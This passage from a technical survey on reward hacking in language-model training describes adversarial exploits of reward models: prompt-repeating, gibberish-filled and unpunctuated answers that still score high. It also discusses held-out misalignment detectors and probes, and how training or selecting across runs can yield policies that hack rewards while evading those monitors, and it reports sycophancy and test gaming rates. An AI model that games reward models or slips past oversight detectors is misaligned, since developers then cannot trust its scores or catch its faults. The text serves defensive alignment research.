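The attack worked on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges rated the attacking answer worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Replacing single words with synonyms was much less effective.

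If the judges disagree with a fifth of the automatic labels, the new reward model learns some preferences that people don't share. An unusual but excellent answer, like the one that used square tiles to add odd numbers, could be labeled as a bad example.

In experiments with real human preferences, policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In simulated experiments, the best true reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

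Retraining also avoids a weakness of penalties. Disagreement was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but had a correlation of −0.70 with quality on the attacker's answers. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds noise to every ordinary answer's reward, whereas Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement only where it is extreme. The same reasoning would support using a distance score to find candidates for retraining instead of subtracting it from every reward.

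After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. This shows that the new reward model resists that attack, but it may still have many other exploits. The attack needs a second model that recognizes the bad answer, so it misses any error that both models share. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policies worse, probably because the examples were too similar to one another.

Beigi and colleagues also tested Adv-RM on exploits that reward models are likely to share. With Adv-RM, sycophancy was 47.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and test gaming was 36.4%, both somewhat higher than after retraining on the Hacker's exploits. A distance alarm could supply exploits that both reward models overrate, as long as those exploits are unusual. Developers would have to refit the alarm after each round, because a reward model trained from scratch has a new representation.

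### Keeping one detector out of training

If every detector influences training, a developer cannot independently check whether the policy has learned to evade them. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for using detectors only to test finished models. In its example, only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass.

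If the developer adds the test to the training objective, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it, and the share of aligned models stays around 10%. If the developer instead runs the test after training and discards the models that fail, half of the remaining models are aligned, because the models that pass include 9% of all models that are aligned and another 9% that are misaligned.

Holding out the test is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six complete runs on average to get one that does. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that the attempts are rarely independent. If one method fails because of an assumption they all share, the others will probably fail too.

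The reply also points out that training on a test can be worthwhile if it makes good models common enough. In the example, training on the test would be better if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%, even if the test then became useless. This is most plausible early in training, when a model may not yet be able to fake the right behavior. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise considers detectors, especially robust ones, useful for developing and even training models. A developer with several detectors can use some in training and keep another for the final test.

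The detector kept for the final test must also make different errors from the detectors used in training. Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge, then gave the policies' answers to three judges not used in training. The first judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the others' fell by 30% to 34%. Holding out a similar judge would have provided little protection, because much the same answers misled all four.

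Held-out probes seemed less affected by changes in activations. When training penalized a probe on layer 22, scores for the same text also fell on layer 18, but not on layer 9 or on two later layers. Probes trained on the same examples may still miss the same hacks from the start. For a distance alarm, a representation from a different model, with a reference set from a different source, would be more independent.

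By restarting training until a run passes, a developer can also select for policies that a held-out detector misses, even if the detector is never part of the reward. Suppose a training method always produces a policy that hacks, and the detector's miss rate stays at 5%. A team that does up to 20 runs, stopping when one passes, has a 64% chance of ending up with a policy that hacks and passes.

Using the alarm to decide when to stop training or which settings to use also optimizes against it. A team that saves 40 versions from each of 25 runs and keeps the one with the fewest alarms is selecting from 1,000 policies. This applies less pressure than a penalty at every training step, but it can be enough to find a policy that hacks the reward without setting off the alarm.

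Choosing InfoRM's settings by MOP, or AdvPO's checkpoints by the width, is a sensible use of a detector, but it involves this kind of leak, because a low MOP or a stable width is then partly a result of the selection.

Part of the effect is due to chance, and a fresh sample can correct it. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints on 1,000 responses each, and the alarm flags an average of 20 responses per checkpoint. The checkpoint with the fewest flags will have only about 12, but on 1,000 new responses from it, the alarm will again flag 20 on average. If the developer has instead selected a policy whose exploits the detector can't recognize, the count will stay low no matter how many new responses the developer tests.
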